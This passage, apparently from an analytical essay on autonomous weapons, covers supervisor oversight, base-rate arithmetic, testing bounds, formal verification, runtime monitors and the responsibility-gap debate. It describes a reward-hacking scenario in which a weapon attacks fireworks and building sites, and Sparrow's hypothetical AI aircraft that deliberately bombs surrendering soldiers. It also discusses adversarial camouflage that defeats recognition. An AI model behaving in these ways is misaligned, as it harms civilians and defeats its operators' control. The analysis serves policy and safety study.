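False alarms: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

Share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) = 0.32

Only about one alarm in three is for a radar, because harmless vehicles so outnumber radars that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were radars, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. To judge how far to trust an alarm, the supervisor therefore needs to know both the detector's test results and how common radars are in the place she is watching.

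In the first case, she has to reject about 20 of every 29 targets the machine proposes. If she approves them all, the munitions will attack about two harmless vehicles for every radar. Suppose she is good at her job and catches 90% of the false alarms while approving every real radar. About two false alarms still get through for every 9.5 real radars, so roughly one attack in six hits the wrong vehicle. If she spends a minute on each target, checking all 29 takes about half an hour of unbroken concentration.

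A better detector gives her less to do but makes its remaining errors harder to catch. If it wrongly flags only 0.02% of the other vehicles, about 98% of its alarms are correct. She might approve 48 correct targets in a row before a wrong one appears, and by then she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

### Measures for the supervisor

Training helps if it covers the right things. The Patriot crew were trained, but not mainly to recognise false alarms. The West Point results suggest that officers can learn to resist bad advice, although nobody has shown which part of their education teaches this. A useful course would cover the detector's known mistakes and how the share of false alarms rises when real targets are rare. It would also need cases in which the machine is right and the officer's first impression is wrong, because Kahn and colleagues argue that reducing over-reliance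 on machines does not automatically reduce aversion to them.

A forced delay locks the approval button for a set time. It would probably have saved the Tornado, because new information was about to arrive. It helps much less if the supervisor just looks at the same still picture for another 30 seconds, and a ship's crew facing a missile has no time for it. Armies could make the delay more useful by requiring the supervisor to complete a task during it, such as noting two features that identify the vehicle as a radar. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people check the output independently.

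A second reviewer helps only if she is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the false alarms and their errors are unrelated. Together they let through only 1%, or about 0.2 of the 19.8 false alarms. But if both see the same cropped picture with "radar" written across it, the label may mislead them both, and the second approval adds little. The second reviewer should therefore judge the unlabelled picture before she learns what the machine or her colleague decided. Requiring both reviewers to approve also means missing more real targets. If each independently rejects one real radar in ten, the pair will miss nearly a fifth of the real radars that the detector finds.

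Planted test errors are meant to keep supervisors alert when a machine is nearly always right. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. A munition's control station could likewise show an occasional school bus labelled as a radar and record whether the operator rejects it. She would get practice at finding errors, and her commander could measure how many she catches. Studies have found that people rely too much on consistently accurate aids, which gives some reason to expect planted errors to work. However, the software must never pass a planted target to a real weapon, and an operator who suspects a test may treat a real bus less seriously. It would be safer to plant errors in exercises and quiet periods than during an attack.

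Workload limits address a cause of missed errors that the other measures leave in place, which is that officers can have too many targets to review carefully. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human targeting process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Spending an hour on each of those 50 would take more than six people working eight-hour shifts every day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in about 17 minutes. An army could limit how many targets each officer approves per shift and let the rest wait.

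Armies buy these systems for their speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), report that a US Army corps used the Maven targeting software to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turned processes of hours or days into seconds. Both parts of that promise can be kept, but people will catch few errors if they too have only seconds to decide. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) treats the problem as institutional, because when commanders reward speed and output, their staff will regard careful judgement as an obstacle, whatever the software does. A cap on approvals is probably the most dependable safeguard, and also the first that an army under pressure would drop.

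### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) that operators who must make life-and-death choices under time pressure, with too much information, are very far from exercising meaningful control. Remote operators are out of physical danger, but they have the same biases and are just as unable to absorb everything in time. She calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes meaningful human certification instead. People would establish that a weapon is fit for a given use before anyone fires it, and would divide the work between human and machine so that the two together make fewer mistakes than humans do now.

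The radar example shows how a supervisor can add error. The better detector produces only 0.2 false alarms for every 1,000 vehicles. If the supervisor wrongly rejects one real radar in ten, she loses about one radar from the same 1,000 vehicles. Even if she catches every false alarm, she misses nearly five radars for each mistaken attack she prevents. A commander might accept that if the wrongly flagged vehicle could be a school bus, but might not in open desert.

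Cummings's argument is strongest for fixed targets. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's account of her view, existing weapons already hit static, well-mapped targets reliably, with no human control once they are in flight. A person watching such a missile approach a bunker could add little except the chance to call it off if someone walked in. She concedes that in 2019 the technology was not ready for changing surroundings. A supervisor with a working link might also see a particular minibus stop beside a radar after launch, which the weapon's certifiers could not have known about.

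Certification and supervision are easier to combine than her contrast suggests. An army could certify the weapon and its crew together. It would plant errors in realistic exercises and measure how many the crew catch late in a shift, with alarms coming as often as they would in war. If the crew catch almost none, the army should stop counting them as a safeguard and judge the weapon as if it were unsupervised. Supervision reduces the problem when the crew have few alarms to judge, time for each, and practice with the machine's mistakes. The problem remains unsolved when targets arrive faster than people can examine them, and on long watches over a machine that is almost always right.

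## Predictability: how far testing and operating limits can bound behaviour

When an army cannot count on a supervisor to catch its weapon's errors, it has to know before launch what the weapon is likely to do. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how the system will behave where it is used and the ability to correct it if it behaves otherwise. Someone who leaves the heating to a thermostat while on holiday has only the first ability, as does the crew of a munition that has flown out of radio range.

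### Reliability, behaviour and effects

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. Outputs and effects can come apart, and both differ from how often the weapon works. That makes three separate things to establish:

- Reliability is how often the weapon works as intended over some range of conditions.
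- Predictability of the system is whether people can say what it will do in a particular situation.
- Predictability of effects is whether they can say what will happen there as a result.

Engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability, according to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. Reliability is often enough for a machine gun, because it usually fails by jamming, which stops it from hitting anyone. An autonomous weapon can fail by attacking the wrong target, so its users also need to know when it will fail.

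Suppose two types of munition each attack the wrong object once in 100 test flights. Type A's mistakes follow no detectable pattern. Type B makes no mistakes over bare ground but always attacks the wrong object over snow, which one of the 100 test flights crossed. The two are equally reliable in these tests. A commander who knows about the snow problem can avoid B's mistakes altogether by waiting for the thaw, while with A she has to accept one wrong attack in 100. If she doesn't know, B is far more dangerous, because after the first heavy snowfall every munition she launches will attack the wrong object.

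A weapon can also be unreliable but fairly predictable. If a munition turns back without attacking on four flights out of ten, its users can plan for that failure rate. The effects of a strike also depend on what is near the target, so a commander may predict the system's behaviour correctly but not its effects. For example, a munition may strike the radar she expected and set off a lorry-load of ammunition parked next to it, killing a family in the farmhouse across the road.

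*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) adopts a related distinction from Holland Michel. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as accurately as it did in tests, while operational predictability concerns whether people can anticipate its individual actions. Holland Michel thinks operational predictability is especially hard to achieve with machines built for varied inputs and changing surroundings. Nobody can list everything such a machine will encounter, and a learning system may reach its goal in ways no person would consider reasonable.

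### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers fly the camera-guided munition past 3,000 civilian vehicles, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. Let p be the true chance that it attacks any one such vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record over n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The testers cannot observe p, but they can work out how large it could be before a clean record became implausible. By convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

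(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials, p comes to 0.001, or 0.1%. A munition with a true error rate of 0.1% would get through all 3,000 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty. The clean record therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%, but not the claim that the munition never makes a mistake.

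To claim a rate below one in a million, the testers would need three million trials without a wrong attack. A single wrong attack raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 trials to support the original 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large force. If an army's munitions pass 100,000 civilian vehicles in a year, they could attack 100 of them and still be consistent with the test results.

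The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers made 100 passes at each of 30 sites, with all the passes at a site made on the same morning and with the same vehicles. If the munition's mistakes depend mainly on the site, the 3,000 passes amount to closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Testing also has to cover the conditions the system will meet in use. Colijn and Podar describe the usual procedure in machine learning, in which data scientists randomly split one collection of data into a part for training and a part for testing. This shows whether the network can handle new pictures that resemble the others in the collection. If none of the pictures contain snow, the test will not reveal a problem with snow.

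Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, creates a further difficulty because it can respond differently to the same input. Testers can still estimate its average error rate, but one correct answer to a picture doesn't guarantee a correct answer the next time the same picture is shown. Mary Cummings, who proposed certifying weapons for particular uses, now considers this kind of AI highly unsuitable for weapons. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she also expects AI-enabled weapons to share the latent faults of self-driving cars, which appear only in certain circumstances. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, likewise calls the technology immature and brittle in its policy note *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025).

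### Why the record stops applying

The 3/n bound holds only while the weapon and its surroundings stay like those in the test. Suppose none of the 3,000 trials took place over snow, but a tenth of the vehicles the munition passes next winter will be standing in it. The tests are compatible with any error rate at all for that tenth. The worst case they leave open is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10%

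That is a hundred times the tested bound. Conditions other than the weather can also change. Colijn and Podar add that the enemy may adopt new uniforms during a long war, making a network trained on the old ones less accurate even though its software stays the same.

In a later UNIDIR report (2021), Holland Michel described the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Inevitable" is fair for complex software that an army uses often enough, but some failures can be foreseen. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives examples of a foreseeable failure and an unforeseeable one. If tests show that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, but never did so in testing, soldiers have no reason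 to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

Enemies also look for weaknesses deliberately. Suppose one pattern of camouflage netting in 10,000 makes the munition attack whatever lies underneath. If each of 3,000 trials used a pattern chosen at random, the testers would have only about a 26% chance of finding it. An enemy who discovers it can drape it over every decoy, making the rare case common. Bode and Watts note that decoys, bad weather and cluttered backgrounds already degrade automatic target recognition.

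A software update also makes the 3,000 clean trials weaker evidence, because they tested the old version. A change meant to stop attacks on harvesters may change how the munition scores vehicles it used to handle correctly.

Testing also becomes harder as more weapons interact. Ten munitions that react to one another form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950, far more combinations than anyone can test. Scharre is more worried about a fault that every copy shares, which he warns could cause mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side. If 500 munitions each have an independent 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong object, the army can expect about one wrong attack for every two launches of the full 500. If a shared fault is instead triggered by a condition that occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 500 will go wrong on that day.

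Kuntz (2025) writes in *How the Department of Defense Can Lead Responsibly* that the US Defense Department does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to systematically assess the accuracy of its AI-enabled weapons, let alone predict it.

### Proving what a program will do

Tests sample a weapon's behaviour. Formal verification, a method from computer science, covers all of it with respect to one property. Engineers write the property as a mathematical statement and prove, with software that checks each step, that the program has it for every possible input. For the loitering munition with a 20-by-20-kilometre search area and one hour to search, they might prove this:

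The warhead arms only if 0 ≤ x ≤ 20 km, 0 ≤ y ≤ 20 km and t ≤ 60 minutes.

Here x and y are the munition's position within the area and t is the time since it began to search. The code that enforces the rule consists of a few comparisons, and the proof shows that the program cannot reach the arming command without passing them. Test flights could not prove this, however many were run. But the proof does not show that x and y are correct. If jamming causes a five-kilometre error in the munition's measured position, it may attack a village outside the area while still obeying the rule.

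Proofs about the neural network are much weaker. Engineers may be able to prove that the score for one picture of a harvester stays below the attack threshold when every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. But they cannot prove that the munition will never attack a harvester. That proof would require a condition on 40,000 pixel values that specifies which pictures show a harvester, and engineers use a network largely because they cannot write such a condition.

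### Does computability theory rule out control?

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make the more radical claim that in some situations a machine provably cannot tell which of two actions is right, even with complete information. In their example, an engineer installs new software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction in it that sends a train into a group of workers after a particular sequence of signals. A robot has to read the code and decide whether to release her or keep her in custody.

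The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input.

1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. Write a second program, D, that takes any program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
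3. Give D its own code. Whichever answer H gives, D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

Englert and colleagues connect this to the railway. For any program B and its input, someone could write switch software that reads a sequence of n signals, runs B for n steps and sends the train towards the workers if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but some sequence of signals will make it kill the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could recognise every switch program that could kill could therefore decide which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible. Englert and colleagues apply the same reasoning to military drones that land on suspicious convoys and inspect the vehicles' autopilots for sabotage.

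The theorem is sound but doesn't rule out control over weapons. It concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, and many individual programs are easy to check. The three authors point out that some programs can be shown to stop, for example because they contain no open-ended loops, and that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. Their construction also needs signal sequences of unlimited length. A munition that takes pictures of fixed size for one hour can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are far too many to check, which is a serious obstacle but unrelated to the theorem. The number of possible pictures with 40,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels has more than 96,000 digits.

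An army is also in a better position than the robot, which has to judge whatever code the engineer brings. If the robot cannot decide, an innocent woman stays in custody. An army can refuse every weapon whose maker does not supply a proof. It will turn away some harmless programs, but this is a small drawback compared with imprisoning someone. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers of intelligent machines hand over a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check, although they also want to ban autonomous weapons. They fear that governments will cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as mathematically unavoidable. This would be a bad excuse for a government that chose to field unverified software.

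### Monitoring the weapon in flight

When engineers cannot prove enough about the network, they can add a runtime monitor, a simpler, separate program that checks the weapon's actions during operation and blocks any that fall outside stated limits. The self-neutralising functions that make some munitions abort outside their search area are monitors of this kind. A monitor can block an attack because the hour is up, without any explanation of why the network gave a harvester a score of 0.94. Because the monitor is small, engineers can verify it formally.

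A more advanced monitor would compare the camera picture with the training pictures and call off the attack if the scene looked too different, for instance because the ground was white. Engineers would have to choose the threshold. A strict one would cancel many good attacks, and a loose one would let the munition attack in the snow. Either setting would miss netting that registers as ordinary in the monitor but not in the network.

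The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the most ambitious operating limit, an "ethical governor" that would halt an attack unless it satisfied rules drawn from the law of war. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, objects that such software would first have to work out which facts are relevant. He illustrates the difficulty with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to fetch its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery but fails to consider that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its successor tries to check every consequence of moving the wagon, including whether the walls will change colour, and the bomb goes off before it finishes.

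Klincewicz concludes that a governor would make a weapon either act rashly or fail to act unless its software became enormously complex, and complex software has more bugs for hackers to exploit. This is a strong argument against any monitor that has to weigh civilian harm, but it has little force against one that checks only the time and the weapon's position, because the designers have already decided what is relevant. Such a monitor can reliably enforce a boundary but can't determine whether an attack inside it is excessive.

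### Freezing the software and testing it again

Some systems could keep learning during a mission, and Holland Michel warns that they may acquire behaviours that nobody has tested. The remedy is to freeze the network before launch, so that the munition flies with the same version that passed the tests. The test results then remain relevant, but the munition cannot adapt when the enemy does, and it keeps any mistake that the tests missed.

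An army therefore has to update its munitions between missions and test them again. If testers can fly 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials take a month, so they can't keep up with a maker who retrains the network every three weeks. They could run 300 trials in three days, but even if the munition never failed, that would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1%. Simulated trials are much faster, but they test the munition only against what the simulator's programmers thought to include. Testers should at least repeat every case in which an earlier version failed. This catches known mistakes that return, but an update can also introduce new ones.

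### Limits on where and how armies use the weapon

Operating limits restrict the situations the software encounters without changing the software. They also reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before anyone can correct it. An unsupervised gun, for example, could fire every round in its magazine.

Older autonomous weapons owe much of their predictability to such limits. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why air-defence guns have been easier to control: their users know roughly where the gun will fire, are there to notice changes, and use it only against simple targets such as incoming missiles. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) observes that, apart from landmines, autonomous targeting began mainly at sea and in the air, where the background is plainer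 and fewer objects can be mistaken for a target. Uncrewed ground vehicles have had mixed success because land is more complicated.

For the loitering munition, limits can achieve what testing could not. Suppose its camera would pass 300 civilian vehicles while searching the full 400 square kilometres, and only three in a square of two by two kilometres. With the bound of 0.1% per vehicle from the 3,000 clean trials, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is at most about:

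Full area: 300 × 0.1% = 30%

Small area: 3 × 0.1% = 0.3%

To reach 0.3% over the full area by testing alone, the army would need a bound of 0.001% per vehicle, which takes 300,000 clean trials. A short search also helps, because fewer vehicles drive into the area before the search ends. But the low figure also depends on where the area is. If the same small square covered part of a town with 5,000 vehicles, the calculation would give five expected attacks on civilians, so the test record would not rule out any outcome. A limit on area therefore needs a limit on civilian presence as well.

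The commander can also restrict the type of target. If the munition may attack only when it both detects a radar signal and recognises a radar vehicle, it will not attack a harvester, even over snow, because a harvester emits no radar. But it can then no longer attack radars that are switched off, which the camera was added to find. Even the stricter rule only approximates what the commander wants to hit, because a radar vehicle whose crew have surrendered could still meet both conditions.

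After surveying 24 types of loitering munition, Bode and Watts recommend that states restrict the area and duration of attacks, keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas, and permit such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, not people. They would also ban machine learning from targeting functions. Their survey suggests that practice is moving the other way, since the range and endurance of these munitions have grown and armies appear to have used them against people and in cities.

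To confine the munition to four square kilometres, the commander must already know where the radar is to within a kilometre or two. If she knows that much, a person could perhaps find the radar with a reconnaissance drone and choose it directly. Autonomy is most useful when she doesn't know where the target is, but then the search area has to be large.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

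Colijn and Podar think none of these measures is sufficient. They conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons, because the systems may change in ways that testers and overseers do not anticipate. In one of their scenarios, an army tells a weapon to reduce enemy presence and measures success by how little gunfire the weapon detects. The weapon begins attacking any source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose.

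The paper's scenarios, including this one, are all invented, and it reports no experiments on weapons. This scenario also assumes a system that can choose its own means, and a radar-seeking munition with a fixed target profile could not discover fireworks as a shortcut. The paper's general claim that it is impossible to control what we do not understand is too strong, since armies have long worked with dogs without fully understanding them. But its observation that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure" applies even to simple weapons with learned recognition, as when the testers flew only over bare ground and did not know that snow was worth testing.

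Wood's standard, that soldiers need only know when a weapon works and when it fails, is easier to meet. It amounts to reliability under known conditions, which is workable for old weapons with long records. For a new network, the standard has to be limited to tested conditions, because users cannot know when the network fails outside them.

Miller treats control as a matter of degree, so he denies that unpredictability necessarily makes meaningful human control impossible, even over weapons that learn. For him, an objector has to show that too little control remains to be morally acceptable. Miller would count several things in a weapon's favour: a short reach, a small warhead, the absence of civilians, good sensor data and no learning during the mission. He is more hesitant about also counting what is at stake, such as a country's survival.

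The argument works for most of these factors because they make a mistake less likely or less harmful. It fails for the last one because a country fighting for its survival may accept more risk, but that doesn't make its forecasts more accurate or reduce the danger to people under the flight path. Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can override, so his argument cannot justify sending an unpredictable munition beyond radio range.

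Kate Devitt, who proposed the advance control directive and now publishes as Conroy, doubts that requiring predictability would do much good. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) points out that "predictable enough" is subjective and depends on what an army is trying to achieve. She adds that humans arguably planned and carried out some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars using software that did exactly what they asked, so a more predictable weapon would not have prevented it.

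She is right that a predictable weapon can serve a criminal purpose, but requiring predictability would still prevent mistakes. Inspecting car brakes likewise prevents accidents, even though it doesn't stop anyone from running people over deliberately. Her point about subjectivity is harder to answer, and it also applies to the Red Cross's call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. No calculation can determine whether one wrong attack in 1,000 is acceptable. But once someone has chosen a figure and stated the conditions, testers can find out whether a weapon meets it.

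One way to judge an autonomous weapon's predictability is to compare it with existing weapons. Conroy notes that most modern weapons leave a gap in time and space between a decision and its impact, and a commander can't say exactly where an artillery shell will land. But gunners know from long experience how widely shells scatter around the aim point, and a slight change in the wind moves the impact only slightly. A learned network's errors may fall much farther from the intended target. A change in the light could send a munition meant for a radar to a farm 15 kilometres away, so its users should allow for a mistake anywhere in the search area. Artillery is a fair comparison only when that area is about as small as the area over which a battery's shells would scatter.

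To judge whether an autonomous munition is safer than human soldiers, an army would need to know how much harm the munition could do in the worst case, as well as its average error rate. Soldiers are unpredictable too, since they tire, panic and disobey orders, as Klincewicz acknowledges. A munition does none of these things and could well make fewer mistakes on average. But soldiers seldom all make the same mistake at once, and Scharre points out that people can use common sense in situations their instructions did not cover. An army could limit the worst-case harm by launching only a few munitions at a time and checking the results before sending more.

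The predictability problem is solved for a weapon that follows stated rules and operates for a short time in a small area without civilians. The clearest case is a ship's gun firing at missiles over empty sea. For a munition that uses a trained neural network, frozen software, repeated tests and tight operating limits reduce the problem, as long as conditions resemble those in the trials. The problem remains open for weapons that learn during a mission, and for trained networks used in towns or against an enemy who has had time to study them. Even a munition that behaves exactly as its testers predicted can have unforeseen effects in a town, because nobody can know hours ahead who will be near the target.

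## Responsibility: the moral argument over a gap

When an autonomous weapon kills someone through a mistake nobody foresaw, it may be impossible to find anyone who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such a gap and whether it would be a reason not to use them.

### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house, its owner is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner could not have allowed for that. With a more complicated machine, the operator learns from the manual what it will do. That knowledge gives her control over the machine, and responsibility passes to her with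 that control.

A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the dog to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. His argument has four steps.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in the light of them.
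2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what it does.
4. It follows that, for some of the harm it causes, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines. He wanted people to find a moral and legal way of dealing with the gap. He also pointed out that societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody blames her, and everyone shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

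The second step is most convincing for machines that learn during use, and armies can avoid much of the problem by freezing a weapon's software before launch. A frozen neural network can still surprise its users, because they can find out what it has learned only by testing it. But someone who cannot predict a machine's next action may still know that the machine is unpredictable, and Miller holds people responsible for using a weapon they knew was unpredictable. Matthias similarly grants that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning machine without a proper warning.

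### Sparrow on weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this deliberately, with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow asks who should be tried when the AI does it, and argues as follows.

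1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for each death in it, and especially for each civilian death.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because her orders influence the weapon's choice but do not determine it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
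5. No one is therefore responsible for the deaths that such a weapon chooses to cause, so it is wrong to use it in war.

Sparrow allows that even a just war may involve accidental deaths for which nobody could justly be held responsible, and he objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no new problem, and compares them to long-range artillery. His argument concerns future machines that have something like beliefs and desires and revise them through experience.

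No weapon described so far comes close to that. When the camera-guided munition attacks a combine harvester in the snow, it has misclassified a picture. For weapons like this one, Matthias's argument from unpredictability is more relevant than Sparrow's argument from autonomy. But most replies address Sparrow's premises, and many of those replies apply to both arguments.

### Must someone be responsible for every death?

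Sparrow defends his first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He writes that to kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. In their first example, engineers are to blame if a bridge collapses because they used too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if he takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault, because making it strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. A system's tolerance level, in their terms, is how reliable it ought to be.

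They think the same scheme works for weapons. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build the weapon to meet it, and commanders use it within its stated limits. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If they all do their part, the weapon may still occasionally kill a civilian, but no one is to blame.

To show when it is fair to expose civilians to such a risk, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between several policies.

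| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 million people at 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 20 million at 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million at 1 in 19 million, 1 million at 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million at no risk, 10 million at 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of everyone else. Those million people could reasonably object. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that a good autonomous weapon is like G, because it removes an army's own soldiers from danger and exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than human soldiers would. They therefore require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as the technology allows.

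The conditions are sensible but hard to verify. An army would need reliable estimates of both risks in the places where it plans to fight, because the same munition might resemble policy G in open country and policy F in a town. Simpson and Müller also acknowledge that such weapons may make war more likely. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each attack but the army attacks three times as often, the total risk to civilians rises by 50%.

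Sparrow could also say that a fair distribution of risk does nothing for the relatives of those killed. Simpson and Müller's discussion of a malaria drug suggests an answer. If the drug causes hallucinations in some patients, but no more than the tolerance level permits, the company is not to blame. But it is responsible for selling something it knew could cause harm, and may owe the patients compensation. An army could likewise owe a family an explanation and compensation for a death that was nobody's fault.

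"Responsible" in Sparrow's first premise can therefore mean "answerable" or "blameworthy". If it means "answerable", the premise is plausible, but an army can satisfy it by requiring someone to answer for the weapon. If it means "blameworthy", the premise is too strong. In any war, a commander may take every precaution against civilian deaths and still cause one that is proportionate to the military advantage. She should have to explain it, but she has not necessarily done anything wrong.

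One dead farmer is not enough to show whether a munition makes more mistakes than it should, just as one patient's hallucinations are not enough to show whether the drug causes them too often. Someone has to count the munition's errors across all its uses, which is impossible if the army keeps no record of what its munitions hit.

### The programmers

Sparrow excuses the programmers for two reasons. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer accepts the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, he thinks blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

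The comparison with parents is weak because a manufacturer, unlike a parent, can decide whether its weapon goes on learning after delivery. If it allows this, it has to answer for that decision, even if it could not have predicted the result. Warning the buyer does not always remove this responsibility. A company that knew its munition attacked harvesters over snow, and could have fixed the fault in a week, should not escape blame by mentioning it on page 200 of the manual.

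Some errors will remain that competent programmers could not have found, and Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to blame the programmers for them.

### The commander

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible if they kill someone. Sparrow agrees that a commander would be responsible in the same way for a weapon that was merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its targets, he thinks the commander would be taking the blame for decisions she did not control.

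Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children are too young to be fully responsible for killing, but they act for themselves, so the adults who send them into battle do not control what they do. He concludes that nobody is responsible when autonomous weapons kill civilians.

Simpson and Müller find this implausible. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him responsible for the killings the children committed. They accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. When two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, perhaps no one was fully responsible, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But those parents had not given their sons a dangerous job. A commander who launches an autonomous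 weapon is more like someone who hands car keys to a learner and lets him drive off alone.

This is a good reply when the weapon is unfit for its task, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who cannot do it properly. It is weaker when the weapon has passed demanding tests, since most people would not call it negligent to lend a car to a licensed driver.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the same premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who keeps the munition on the ground prevents every death it would have caused.

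But people often have this kind of control without deserving blame. The head of a postal service could have kept a parcel bomb from arriving by stopping all deliveries that day, but nobody blames her, because she had no reason to expect a bomb. The first step of Matthias's argument required knowledge as well as the ability to choose. A commander usually has more of that knowledge than the postal head, since she is sending out a weapon and can ask how often it goes wrong. How much blame the commander deserves therefore depends mainly on what she knew or could have found out.

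Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that the responsibility a human soldier would have had for the killing itself falls on those who delegate the killing to the machine, above all commanders. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for its actions. Schieman replies that, by a standard this strict, no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community.

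Schieman also argues that one person's guilt does not reduce another's, using a case from the Iraq War. An American soldier named Steven Green and several others raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green for the crime, but he also blames the officers who left Green in his post, and thinks they would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone.

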